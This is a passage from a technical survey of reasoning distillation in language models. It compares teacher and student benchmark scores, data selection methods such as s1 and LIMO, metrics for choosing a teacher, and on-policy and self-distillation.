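|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1189 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1205 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1481 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1691 |
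| Llama 70B student | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1633 |
| Dev2 checkpoint | 74.0% | 95.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 1687 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2029 |

The smallest student scored higher on AIME than GPT-4o, a much more general model from OpenAI (28.9% to 9.3%). It scored lower on GPQA Diamond (33.8% to 49.9%) and LiveCodeBench (16.9% to 32.9%). So a small model can learn to do contest mathematics well without becoming good at everything its teacher does. The starting model also mattered, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama student did no better on AIME than a Qwen student less than half its size.

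### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

A developer could also train a mid-sized model directly with reinforcement learning, without a teacher. DeepSeek-AI tried this on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base, training it for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 answers | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
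|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 60.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation | 72.6% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Distillation scored higher on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. This is a strong reason to distill for anyone who already has a good teacher. But the comparison leaves out what it took to train the teacher, which gained its ability from reinforcement learning on a far larger base model. DeepSeek-AI concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

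The advantage doesn't require 800,000 demonstrations. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base model on R1's responses to all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, with one response per problem. They compared it with three public models that other groups had trained from that base by reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 problems.

| Test | Base model | Best of the three reinforcement-learning models | Distilled on 920 traces |
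|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| HMMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 1.9% | 20.9% | 34.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9% | 57.7% | 60.0% |
| MATH-500 | 70.1% | 90.7% | 93.8% |

Training on old AIME problems is good preparation for new ones, so the AIME results may overstate the method's benefits. However, the student also led on HMMT, a different contest, and narrowly on science questions, which it had not trained on. Its answers took about 14,000 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 1,100 for the base model, so part of what it learned was to reason at greater length.

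### What a thousand traces can do

Two other groups looked for the smallest useful set of demonstrations. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already answer. From the remaining 24,496, they drew 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favoring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

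Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a contest of 30 problems, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or 15 correct answers. The researchers then used software at test time that could suppress the model's attempts to end its reasoning and insert the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work and correct a mistake. This raised accuracy to 56.7%, or 17 correct answers. The teacher scored 60.0%, or 18.

Models trained on 1,000 examples picked at random, only for length, or only for variety scored about 30 points lower on AIME, on average, than the model trained on the chosen 1,000. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the chosen set.

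Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, selected examples even more strictly. They started with tens of millions of problems, dropped those that a 7-billion-parameter model solved in a few attempts, and then kept only problems on which R1 and other strong models also failed fairly often. That left 817, which they paired with carefully chosen solutions. Their model reached 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. An earlier model, trained on about a hundred times as many examples, had scored 6.5% and 59.2%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, because the problems and the style of the solutions changed too.

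Larger sets still seem to help. DeepSeek-AI's 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME, well above both of these models. It was trained on about 800 times as many demonstrations as s1, but its teacher was also stronger. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever do as well.

### Training on wrong answers

These small sets contain surprisingly many wrong answers, given that imitation copies a teacher's mistakes. A language model judged only 53.6% of the s1 examples correct. R1 got 85.4% of the old AIME problems right, and Hu and colleagues kept its wrong responses too.

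Muennighoff and colleagues say they cared more about the process of reasoning than about correct solutions. This makes some sense for long traces. A trace of several thousand tokens can contain hundreds of sound steps and a single error that makes the answer wrong, and the student may never see that problem again. A teacher that made the same error on every problem would do far more damage. The results show that a student can still learn when many of the answers are wrong, but equally hard problems with fewer wrong answers might have taught it more.

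A stricter filter can also remove too much data. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), researchers hand-checked a teacher's correct answers to multiple-choice questions about dates and removed those with faulty reasoning. Students trained on the remaining examples did 5 to 11% worse than students trained on all the examples with correct answers. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between the quality and number of examples.

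### Teaching a skill or drawing one out

Ye and colleagues argue that a few hundred examples could not teach a model to do competition mathematics. They conclude that the model must have acquired the knowledge in pretraining, and that the examples only show how to use it, by working at length and checking each step. On this view, the number of examples needed depends on how much knowledge the model already has and hardly at all on the task's difficulty. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which draws on the s1 work, also concludes that reasoning ability is latent in the pretrained weights.

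The best evidence for this view is that s1 gained little from another 58,000 examples. A model that was learning mathematics from its demonstrations should benefit from more of them. The approach also seems to need a capable student. Liu, Yan and colleagues later reported that the LIMO team had found its method did poorly on models of around 7 billion parameters, which presumably had less knowledge to draw out.

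Both s1 and LIMO started from instruct models, and Hu and colleagues point out that these had typically already been trained with reinforcement learning. An ability that looks latent might have come from that earlier training. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in their own experiment by starting from the base model, and they still got a large gain from 920 traces.

The other complication, which is harder to remove, is that recent pretraining data contains text written by other models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train its base model included many answers generated by OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Some of the ability that a teacher seems to draw out may therefore come from earlier, accidental distillation. To avoid this problem, DeepSeek-AI applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the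 first reasoning model. The trained model reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruct version, so a model can develop some of this ability without having seen a reasoning model's traces.

Part of what the student learns from the teacher is a way of working. Hu and colleagues counted words in the models' answers to AIME problems. The base model and the reinforcement-learning models wrote orderly, step-by-step solutions and almost never used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". R1 and its student used them constantly. The student had learned more than the words themselves. When the researchers blocked it from producing them, its accuracy fell but stayed comparable, and it found other ways to express doubt or change direction.

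Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result with a different method in *ReJump*. They turn each trace into a tree of partial solutions and record when the model calculates, checks an earlier step or goes back to try something else. Distilled models inherited their teachers' patterns of moving around the tree.

A base model can write "wait" but hardly ever does, so whether the traces teach this habit or draw it out is partly a matter of definition. A more useful question is whether the new style lets the student solve problems it couldn't solve before.

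### A test of knowledge against style

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate the two things a teacher's traces might carry, which are knowledge that the student lacks and a better way of reasoning with what it has. They compared three models:

- The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.
- The DeepSeek model was DeepSeek-AI's student built on that base, with about 800,000 demonstrations. Kim and colleagues assumed that these had brought in new knowledge.
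- The reasoning-only model was their own. They gave the base model 256 attempts at each of 7,500 training questions from MATH and discarded every question it never solved. For the others, a teacher called QwQ-32B wrote solutions, and the base model trained on up to four correct ones per question. Since the base model could already solve all these questions occasionally, the researchers reasoned that the solutions would teach it style but no new knowledge.

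Both distilled models were more accurate than the base model. The reasoning-only model scored 68% on MATH-500, up from the base model's 60%. But only the DeepSeek model improved coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. On the 2025 AIME, it solved 70.0% of problems in 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7% in either 256 or 512 attempts. The reasoning-only model led the base model when both had few attempts, but the base model overtook it as the number of attempts grew.

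The difference arose on the hardest problems. The base model solved 18 of the MATH-500 problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. After training, the reasoning-only model never solved seven of these, while the DeepSeek model never solved two. Kim and colleagues conclude that a better style of reasoning raises overall accuracy but lowers success on the hardest problems, much as reinforcement learning does, and that only new knowledge extends coverage.

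The first half of this conclusion has good support, including from another of their experiments. They trained the same base model on correct solutions from a version of itself that had been through reinforcement learning. The base model's test accuracy rose from 62.6% to 74.2%, close to the 74.8% of the reinforcement-learned version, even though that version had no outside teacher to learn facts from. Training on the base model's own correct solutions raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

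The claim about knowledge is weaker because the two distilled models differ in many other ways. They had different teachers, and the reasoning-only model trained on fewer than 30,000 traces, while the other trained on about 800,000. Discarding the unsolved questions changed little, because the base model solved 97.2% of the training questions at least once. The main difference was that one model trained on a small set of fairly easy questions and the other on a very large set that included much harder ones. The gap on AIME is also only four problems out of 30.

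A cleaner test would use one teacher and two sets with equal numbers of traces, one for problems the student sometimes solves and one for problems it never solves. The curriculum experiment by Cai and colleagues comes closer to this. The student's coverage improved with teacher traces for only 20 problems per round, which is very little material for conveying new knowledge.

### The best model is not always the best teacher

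If a teacher's traces carry knowledge and good habits, a stronger teacher should produce a better student. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* with 11 teachers and five students. Each teacher wrote one solution to each of 5,000 mathematics problems, and each student trained separately on each teacher's solutions. The researchers repeated the procedure three times and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy for seven of the teachers and four of the students, averaged over four mathematics tests.

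| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3% | 77.2% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1% | 77.1% | 28.1% | 47.3% | 29.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 66.7% | 15.2% | 40.7% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 76.8% | 28.2% | 51.8% | 33.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 77.4% | 27.1% | 52.0% | 33.0% |
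| Qwen3-8B | 82.5% | 74.6% | 26.5% | 52.0% | 34.2% |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0% | 68.8% | 22.8% | 47.6% | 30.6% |

No student did best with the highest-scoring teacher. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, outscored QwQ-32B but was a much worse teacher for every student. Across all 11 teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's own score and its student's score is about 0.5 for the largest student and close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. A teacher's strength therefore seems to matter very little unless the student is able to follow its traces.

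Yang and colleagues also say that weak teachers can work poorly for strong students, and give Qwen3-4B-Thinking with the 14-billion-parameter student as an example. Their figures don't support this, because that pair came within a point of that student's best result. The figures do support their observation that teachers from an unfamiliar model family tend to do worse, although most of the students and many of the good teachers were Qwen models.

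Results like these are a reason to choose a teacher by experiment. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on building open datasets for reasoning, tests the teacher separately from the answer filter, with different filters for mathematics, programming and science. Training a student for every candidate teacher takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for a way to predict the result.

### Predicting which traces will suit a student

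A student model learns little from traces that it could almost have written itself, and very unfamiliar traces are too hard for it to learn from. Familiarity is usually measured by surprisal, the negative log of the probability that the student gives to each token, which is low for familiar traces. Low surprisal did not predict the best student in one comparison of six teachers for Qwen2.5-7B. The traces with the lowest surprisal, from Magistral-Small, produced one of the weaker students, and those with the highest, from GPT-OSS-20B, produced the worst.

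Yang and colleagues combine surprisal with rank, the position of the token in the student's list of likely next tokens. A token may have a low probability and still be the student's second or third choice. Their metric for a trace is

RSR = Σ rank(t) / Σ surprisal(t)

summed over its tokens, and lower is better. Suppose the tokens in two traces have an average rank of 3, but the average surprisal is 1 in one trace and 2 in the other. The ratios are 3 and 1.5. The metric favours the second trace, which surprises the student more while staying just as close to the top of its list.

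Across the 11 teachers, this ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' performance after training, far higher than that of the teachers' own scores. It also beat the other metrics that Yang and colleagues tried, both for choosing a teacher and for choosing among traces for the same problem. The evidence is all from mathematics, and 11 teachers is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

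Another approach tests whether a student can use a trace at all. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and let it write the rest. The student's prefix recovery is the share of its continuations that reach the right answer. The researchers tested three Qwen3 models on 1,000 solutions and classified the solutions as "robust" or "fragile", mainly by how well the smallest model performed.

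| Student | All solutions | Robust solutions | Fragile solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 71.0% | 94.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.7B | 85.5% | – | – |
| 4B | 91.9% | 99.1% | 84.8% |

So the same correct solution may help one student but be nearly useless to another. In the ferry problem, a student that reads "the other 4 carry 18 − 5 = 13 each" then only has to multiply and add. If it still fails, a whole trace in that style is unlikely to help it much.

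The measure includes no attempts without a prefix, so a high score may only mean that the student could have solved the problem anyway. And if the smallest model's failures define the fragile group, chance probably explains some of the larger models' improvement on that group.

Li and colleagues used the results to explain when it helps to train on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of on its text alone. This takes more compute because the teacher has to process every trace. On a set of olympiad problems, it raised accuracy by 4.3 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter student and 2.6 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Accuracy didn't change for the next size up and fell by 1.0 point for the one after that. The small students, which often couldn't continue a correct solution, gained most from training on information about which alternative tokens the teacher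 rated as likely.

Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, tailor the demonstrations to the student's abilities. The student attempts each problem several times. If at least 60% of attempts fail and at least 80% of the failures give the same answer, the error counts as stubborn. The ferry problem would count if eight of the nine failed attempts gave 175. For stubborn errors, the teacher sees one of the failed attempts and writes several corrections, each addressing the mistake in a different way. For errors with no common answer, it instead supplies a complete framework for the solution.

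Among the correct candidates, the method picks the one whose first eight sentences after the mistake are most probable under the student. Zhu and colleagues ignore the later sentences because these are easy to predict once the mistake has been corrected. Their method had the highest average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for both students they tested. Favouring traces that the student finds likely seems to conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, but every candidate here corrects an error that the student made, so even the most likely one contains something new.

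### Tracing sentences back to the teacher

A student could imitate its teacher on the training problems but revert to its earlier behaviour on new ones. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested for this by having distilled models answer new problems, then computing each sentence's probability under the teacher, the student before distillation, and the student after it. They defined a sentence's probability as the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so that long sentences aren't penalised. The figures below are invented to show how the method classifies sentences.

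| Type | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 95% | 94% | 95% | All three models would write it |
| Teacher | 60% | 5% | 55% | The teacher favours it far more than the old student did |
| Student | 10% | 50% | 45% | An old habit that survived |
| Boosted | 30% | 28% | 60% | Both models knew it, and distillation made it more likely |

In a trace for the ferry problem, "6 × 18 = 108" would probably be a shared sentence and "Check another way" a teacher sentence. Calling the second a teacher sentence doesn't mean that the old student could never have written it.

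Liu and colleagues examined two students of R1 models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a later LIMO model. On AIME and GPQA Diamond, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average, so the students had applied their training to new problems. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of a response, where the model analyses the question and plans its approach, and were more common in correct responses than in wrong ones.

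Boosted sentences were more common in the later parts of correct responses in the LIMO model, but in the two smaller models they were more common in wrong responses. Distillation evidently strengthens some of a student's existing habits, good or bad, which complicates the idea that a few examples simply release a hidden ability.

Problem difficulty could explain these correlations, since easy problems yield more correct responses and may also be the ones on which a student finds its teacher's approach easiest to follow. Liu and colleagues therefore tested what happens when students train on responses with more teacher sentences. When a dataset offered several responses by one teacher to the same question, they chose the one with the most. Across four pairings of teacher and student, one of which used QwQ-32B's answers from the OpenThoughts dataset, average accuracy was 1.7 to 2.5 points higher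 than with a random choice. Counting sentences favours long responses, so some of the gain may come from length.

### How close the students came

DeepSeek-AI's 32-billion-parameter student achieved 97% of R1's score on MATH-500, 91% on AIME, and 87% on both GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The MATH-500 figure is the least impressive, because nearly every good model does well on that benchmark. The student got 5.7% of its problems wrong, about twice R1's 2.7%. Compared with Dev2, which apparently wrote the traces, the student was 1.4 points behind on AIME and level on Codeforces, but more than 8 points behind on GPQA Diamond.

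Smaller students lost far more on some tasks than on others. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 47% on GPQA Diamond, 36% on AIME and 26% on LiveCodeBench. Science questions like those in GPQA Diamond require facts as well as reasoning, and a small model has less room to store facts. The steep losses in programming and on AIME suggest that a small student also has trouble completing long solutions without mistakes.

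Yang and colleagues tested 55 student-teacher pairings, and no student beat its teacher. The closest was Qwen3-14B, which came within about two points of Magistral-Small, one of the weakest teachers. Size alone doesn't explain the gaps, because Qwen3-4B scored 61.9% after training on solutions from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which has the same number of parameters and scored 87.3%. Five thousand solutions were not enough to reproduce everything the teacher had gained from its own, much longer training.

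Nearly all these results come from mathematics, programming and science questions with short, checkable answers. DeepSeek-AI also tested R1 on factual recall, writing and following instructions, but it reports results for the students on only the five benchmarks in the table.

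## Experiments with equal, weaker and self-supplied teachers

Students trained on a stronger model's traces usually score lower than that model. A capable student can easily outscore a weaker teacher, since it may already do so before training. The better comparison is with what the student would have scored without that teacher. Even a gain over that score may have little to do with the teacher, because most of these experiments also use an answer key, written solutions or extra computing power.

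### Weaker teachers

The best-known early test is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. They fine-tuned strong pretrained models on labels from weaker ones, mistakes included, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. The students generally outscored their teachers, but usually did worse than the same students trained on correct labels. They probably outscored their teachers by drawing on skill from their own pretraining, an effect that Moniri and Hassani later proved in a simple setting.

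Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, added an answer key and a budget. Generating one token with a model of P parameters takes about 2P arithmetic operations. If both models write solutions of the same average length, equal budgets mean

S_weak = (P_strong / P_weak) × S_strong

where S is the number of solutions sampled per problem. Gemma2-9B can therefore write three solutions for the price of one from Gemma2-27B. Suppose the large model solves a problem on 30% of attempts and the small one on 15%. One attempt by the large model succeeds 30% of the time, while three by the small one produce at least one success 39% of the time. With ten attempts against 30, the chances are 97% and 99%, so the advantage shrinks as the budget grows. If the small model succeeded on only 5% of attempts, three tries would give 14% and the large model would be the better buy.

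On MATH, the small model's solutions covered 11% more problems than the large model's at the low budget and 6% more at the high one. Bansal and colleagues kept the solutions whose final answers were correct, then trained three students on each model's solutions. The table shows how much better each student did with the small model's data, as a percentage of its score with the large model's data.

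| Student | 3 solutions against 1 | 30 solutions against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | +6.0% | +5.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | +3.8% | +2.0% |
| Gemma2-27B | +5.8% | +4.3% |

The last row is surprising because the 27-billion-parameter model learned more from a weaker model's solutions than from its own. The gains are relative, so a 4.3% gain on a score of 40% would be less than two percentage points. Any one of the gains could be noise, but all six are in the same direction.

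The small model's advantage came largely from filtering with the answer key and from the larger number of samples. When both models wrote one solution per problem, the small model's data was worse. It was also slightly worse at equal compute without the answer key, since more than 65% of both models' unfiltered solutions were wrong. A cheaper teacher can still produce better training data without a key if it is nearly as accurate as the expensive one. Gemini 1.5 Flash could write 35 solutions for the price of one from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its data produced better students even without filtering.

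A weak teacher can also help during pretraining, where the ordinary text acts as a correction. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained students on the loss

L = (1 − α) · L_text + α · KL(T ‖ S)

where L_text is the usual next-token loss and the second term pulls the student S towards the teacher T's probabilities for every possible next token. With a weak teacher, a small α works best, because the student then relies mostly on the text. Their main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. The table shows its improvement over ordinary pretraining, with the best of six values of α for each measure. For perplexity, where lower is better, a positive figure means a fall.

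| Teacher's size and training tokens | Perplexity, similar text | Perplexity, other kinds of text | Accuracy on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 10 billion | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 0.7B, 30 billion | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 0.7B, 50 billion | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 1.7B, 50 billion (equal to the student) | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B, 300 billion | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8.0B, 300 billion | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

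Lu and Liu stress a 1.3% relative gain in accuracy, about half a percentage point, from a teacher with less than half the student's size and less training. But pairs of ordinary models in the same study that differed only in random seed were as much as 0.7 points apart, and choosing the best α on the benchmarks themselves inflates the figures. The perplexity gain from the equal teacher is more convincing, because changing the seed moved perplexity by less than 1%.

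However, training the equal teacher takes as much compute as training the student. Using that compute to train the student for twice as long lowers its perplexity on other kinds of text by about 11%, compared with 3.5% from distillation. A weak or equal teacher therefore makes sense mainly when it already exists, as a developer's previous model does, or when text is scarce.

### Teachers that start with the answer

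A small model that can't solve a problem may still be able to explain a solution. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, put both the question and its solution in the teacher's prompt and trained the teacher to write an explanation connecting them. STaR's hints also revealed the answer, but STaR kept any trace that reached it. Here the reward depends on how a student model responds to the explanation:

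reward = log π_S(solution | question, explanation) − λ · KL(T ‖ S)

The first term is high when the explanation makes the solution probable for the student. On its own, it would reward an explanation of the ferry problem that just repeated "160". The second term compares the probability of each explanation token under the teacher, which is given the solution, with its probability under the student, which is given only the question. The student would assign "160" a low probability as the first step, so the penalty is large. Both terms combine an average over tokens with the value for the single worst token, so that one impossible leap isn't averaged away in a long explanation.

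The teacher started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which solved only 10% of AIME 2024 problems. Cetin and colleagues compared its explanations with DeepSeek-R1's traces, cleaned up by another group, for the same questions. The table shows average scores across AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

| Student and number of demonstrations | Before training | R1's traces | The 7B teacher's explanations |
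|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1,000 | 39.2% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| 7B, 17,000 | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32B, 1,000 | 53.2% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 32B, 17,000 | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The lead in the last row is one problem on AIME, two on MATH-500 and three on GPQA Diamond, which is well within noise. The leads with 1,000 demonstrations are larger, but it is still safer to conclude that the small teacher matched R1, a model nearly 100 times its size, than that it beat R1. The 32-billion-parameter student also solved two thirds of the AIME problems, far more than its teacher's starting model could.

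The solutions supplied information that the teacher couldn't have produced itself. R1 may also have contributed to the quality of the explanations, because the teacher was first briefly fine-tuned on R1's traces. After that fine-tuning, but before any reinforcement learning, the researchers drew 16 explanations per question and trained a student on the ones with the highest reward. This gave 90% of the improvement from training on R1's traces, so the reward is clearly good at picking useful explanations.

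A second experiment shows the value of known solutions more clearly. It used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The teacher had never trained on Countdown, but it wrote explanations of 16,000 solved puzzles. A student trained on those explanations outscored models that trained on Countdown by reinforcement learning and had to find the solutions themselves.

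### Editing the student's own attempts

Instead of writing a new explanation, a teacher can correct what the student wrote. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, call their version REDIST. They tested it on questions whose answers require connecting facts from several supplied documents. For each of 4,000 training questions from a set called MuSiQue, it works as follows:

1. The student, Qwen3-8B, makes four attempts. A frozen copy of the student reads them, and the method picks the one that makes the correct answer most probable, preferring attempts that reached it.
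2. If the attempt was correct, a rewriting model improves its reasoning using the documents, without seeing the answer key.
3. If the attempt was wrong, the rewriting model also receives the correct answer and repairs the reasoning.
4. The frozen copy reads the original and the edited versions. The method keeps one from which the copy recovers the correct answer or, if there is none for a failed attempt, trains the student on the answer alone.

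Li and colleagues usually used Qwen3-14B as the rewriter, but they also tried the student itself and a model half the student's size. The table shows accuracy on new MuSiQue questions and on 2Wiki, a related dataset that the student never trained on.

| Training | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% |
| Answers alone | 56.2% | 47.9% |
| Own correct attempts, unedited | 42.6% | 52.1% |
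| Best of four own attempts, unedited | 55.2% | 57.7% |
| Own attempts, with answer hints as in STaR | 51.0% | 61.3% |
| REDIST, 4B rewriter | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| REDIST, the student as rewriter | 59.3% | 67.0% |
| REDIST, 14B rewriter | 58.4% | 68.6% |

Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the differences among the best methods on MuSiQue are too small to interpret, but the benefit of editing on 2Wiki is large enough to interpret. The student did about as well with its own edits as with the larger model's, so the gain doesn't depend on a stronger teacher. Some of the improvement over the untrained model may come from format, because a response that ran out of space before giving its answer scored zero.

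The 14-billion-parameter rewriter changed only about 1% of the tokens in correct attempts, compared with 30% in failed ones. When Li and colleagues left failed attempts unrepaired, accuracy on 2Wiki fell from 68.6% to 62.6%. The repairs again depended heavily on the answer key, which identified the failed attempts and supplied the answer that the reasoning had to reach. Starting from the student's draft also helped. When the rewriter wrote new reasoning without seeing the draft, accuracy on 2Wiki was only 48.3%.

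### On-policy distillation

In all the methods so far, the student trains on a finished text. In on-policy distillation, it trains on its own responses:

1. The student samples a complete response to a prompt.
2. The teacher computes its own probability for each token after the same preceding text, which gives the token's score, log π_T − log π_S.
3. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. The student then writes new responses.

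Suppose the student is working out the afternoon's crossings in the ferry problem. It correctly writes that four full crossings would carry 72 cars, then subtracts 5 instead of 20. If the student gave that "5" a probability of 80% and the teacher gives it 2%, the score is log(0.02/0.80), or −3.7. The next step, 72 − 5 = 67, follows correctly from the mistake, so both models give it a high probability and its score is close to zero. The token scores therefore show where the error is, which an answer key does not.

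Averaged over the student's responses, the procedure minimises

KL(S ‖ T) = E_{y∼S}[log π_S(y | x) − log π_T(y | x)]

This is the reverse KL divergence. Ordinary distillation minimises KL(T ‖ S), which averages over the teacher's responses instead. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning beyond Teacher* that developers usually credit each token with only its own score and ignore its effect on later tokens.

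Whether the teacher or the student writes the training text matters because errors accumulate. A student that departs from its teacher's way of working on 1% of steps will do so at least once in 63% of 100-step solutions. From then on, it is continuing a text unlike any in its demonstrations, which contain few of its characteristic mistakes and so give it little practice in recovering from them. Ordinary distillation also trains the student partly on passages it would never reach by itself. On-policy distillation instead trains the student on the situations it gets into, including those after a mistake. The teacher's scores may be less reliable there, though, because a strong teacher seldom continues such a text either.

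The reverse divergence also penalizes a loss of variety only lightly. If a teacher uses two methods equally often and the student uses only one of them, KL(S ‖ T) is log 2, or about 0.69, while KL(T ‖ S) is infinite. A small student can therefore keep to the method it handles best, though it loses some of its teacher's variety.

Yang and colleagues compared imitation of a teacher's text with on-policy distillation, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher that averaged 59.7% on four sets of contest problems. A 4-billion-parameter student rose from 15.4% to 35.1% with imitation and to 42.6% with on-policy distillation. A 1.7-billion-parameter student rose from 8.8% to 13.5% with imitation and to 23.1% with on-policy distillation. The advantage over imitation is far too large to be noise, but both students still scored well below the teacher.

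### The same model with extra context

A copy of the student can serve as its teacher, because both divide text into the same tokens and the developer can read the copy's probabilities. The copy becomes a useful teacher if its prompt contains something that the student's prompt lacks, such as a worked solution. The student answers from the question alone, the copy scores each token of the answer with the solution in its prompt, and training teaches the student to behave as if its own prompt had included the solution. Wu and Raghunathan trained their verifier this way.

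Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A Stronger Teacher Within*, tested this kind of self-distillation on four models, using reference solutions as the extra context for mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 37.6% to 44.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but by less than one point for each of the other three. Reinforcement learning for the same length of time did better on all four. The researchers were comparing self-distillation with their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully.

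The scoring model has the same weights as the student, so any new information comes from the solutions. But because it has read the solution, it may favour a step that makes sense only to someone who already knows the rest of the argument. Chen and colleagues cite work in which this kind of training encouraged shortcuts and made models worse at new problems.

### Extrapolating beyond the teacher

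Perfect on-policy distillation produces a copy of the teacher. To get past it, Yang and colleagues add a reference model, usually the student as it was before training. They compare the teacher with the reference and push the student further in the direction in which the two differ. The ideal student satisfies

π_S ∝ π_T · (π_T / π_ref)^(λ − 1)

With λ = 1, the student copies the teacher. With λ above 1, it exaggerates the teacher's differences from the reference model, a method called reward extrapolation, or ExOPD. If the reference model takes the right step in a problem 20% of the time and the teacher takes it 60% of the time, the student's target with λ = 1.25 is 70%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the step is right, so if the teacher were more likely than the reference model to make a mistake, extrapolation would amplify that too.

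For each sampled token, the score becomes

A = (log π_T − log π_S) + (λ − 1)(log π_T − log π_ref)

as *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) sets out. The new term is positive wherever the teacher favours a token more than the reference model does, so the student still gets a push after it has matched the teacher.

In the main test, the student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the teacher was the same model after Yang and colleagues had trained it on mathematics by reinforcement learning.

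| Model | Average on four mathematics contests |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% |
| Teacher after 100 more steps of reinforcement learning | 46.9% |
| Student, on-policy distillation | 46.5% |
| Student, reward extrapolation | 48.0% |

The extrapolating student beat its teacher on all four contests and, in a separate experiment, on all three programming benchmarks, but the margins are small. The contests contain only about 120 problems, and with 32 attempts at each, the difference between two models has a standard error of up to about one point. Plain distillation, which has no obvious reason to beat the teacher, scored half a point higher than it. The researchers also chose λ = 1.25 after trying several values on the same benchmarks, and they don't report how much the results vary between training runs. So the two-point lead is probably real, but its size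 is uncertain.

The teacher was trained using an answer key, and extrapolation adds no new facts. It assumes that reinforcement learning moved the model in a good direction but stopped too early. The extra training in the table slightly supports this assumption, since the teacher was still improving. Extrapolating as far as λ = 1.5 could make training unstable and reduce accuracy, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the student favoring tokens on which the teacher and reference differ unusually widely. The method also does not close the gap between models of very different sizes. With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, it raised the 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6% to 45.3%, still more than 14 points below the teacher.

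### The same model with extra compute

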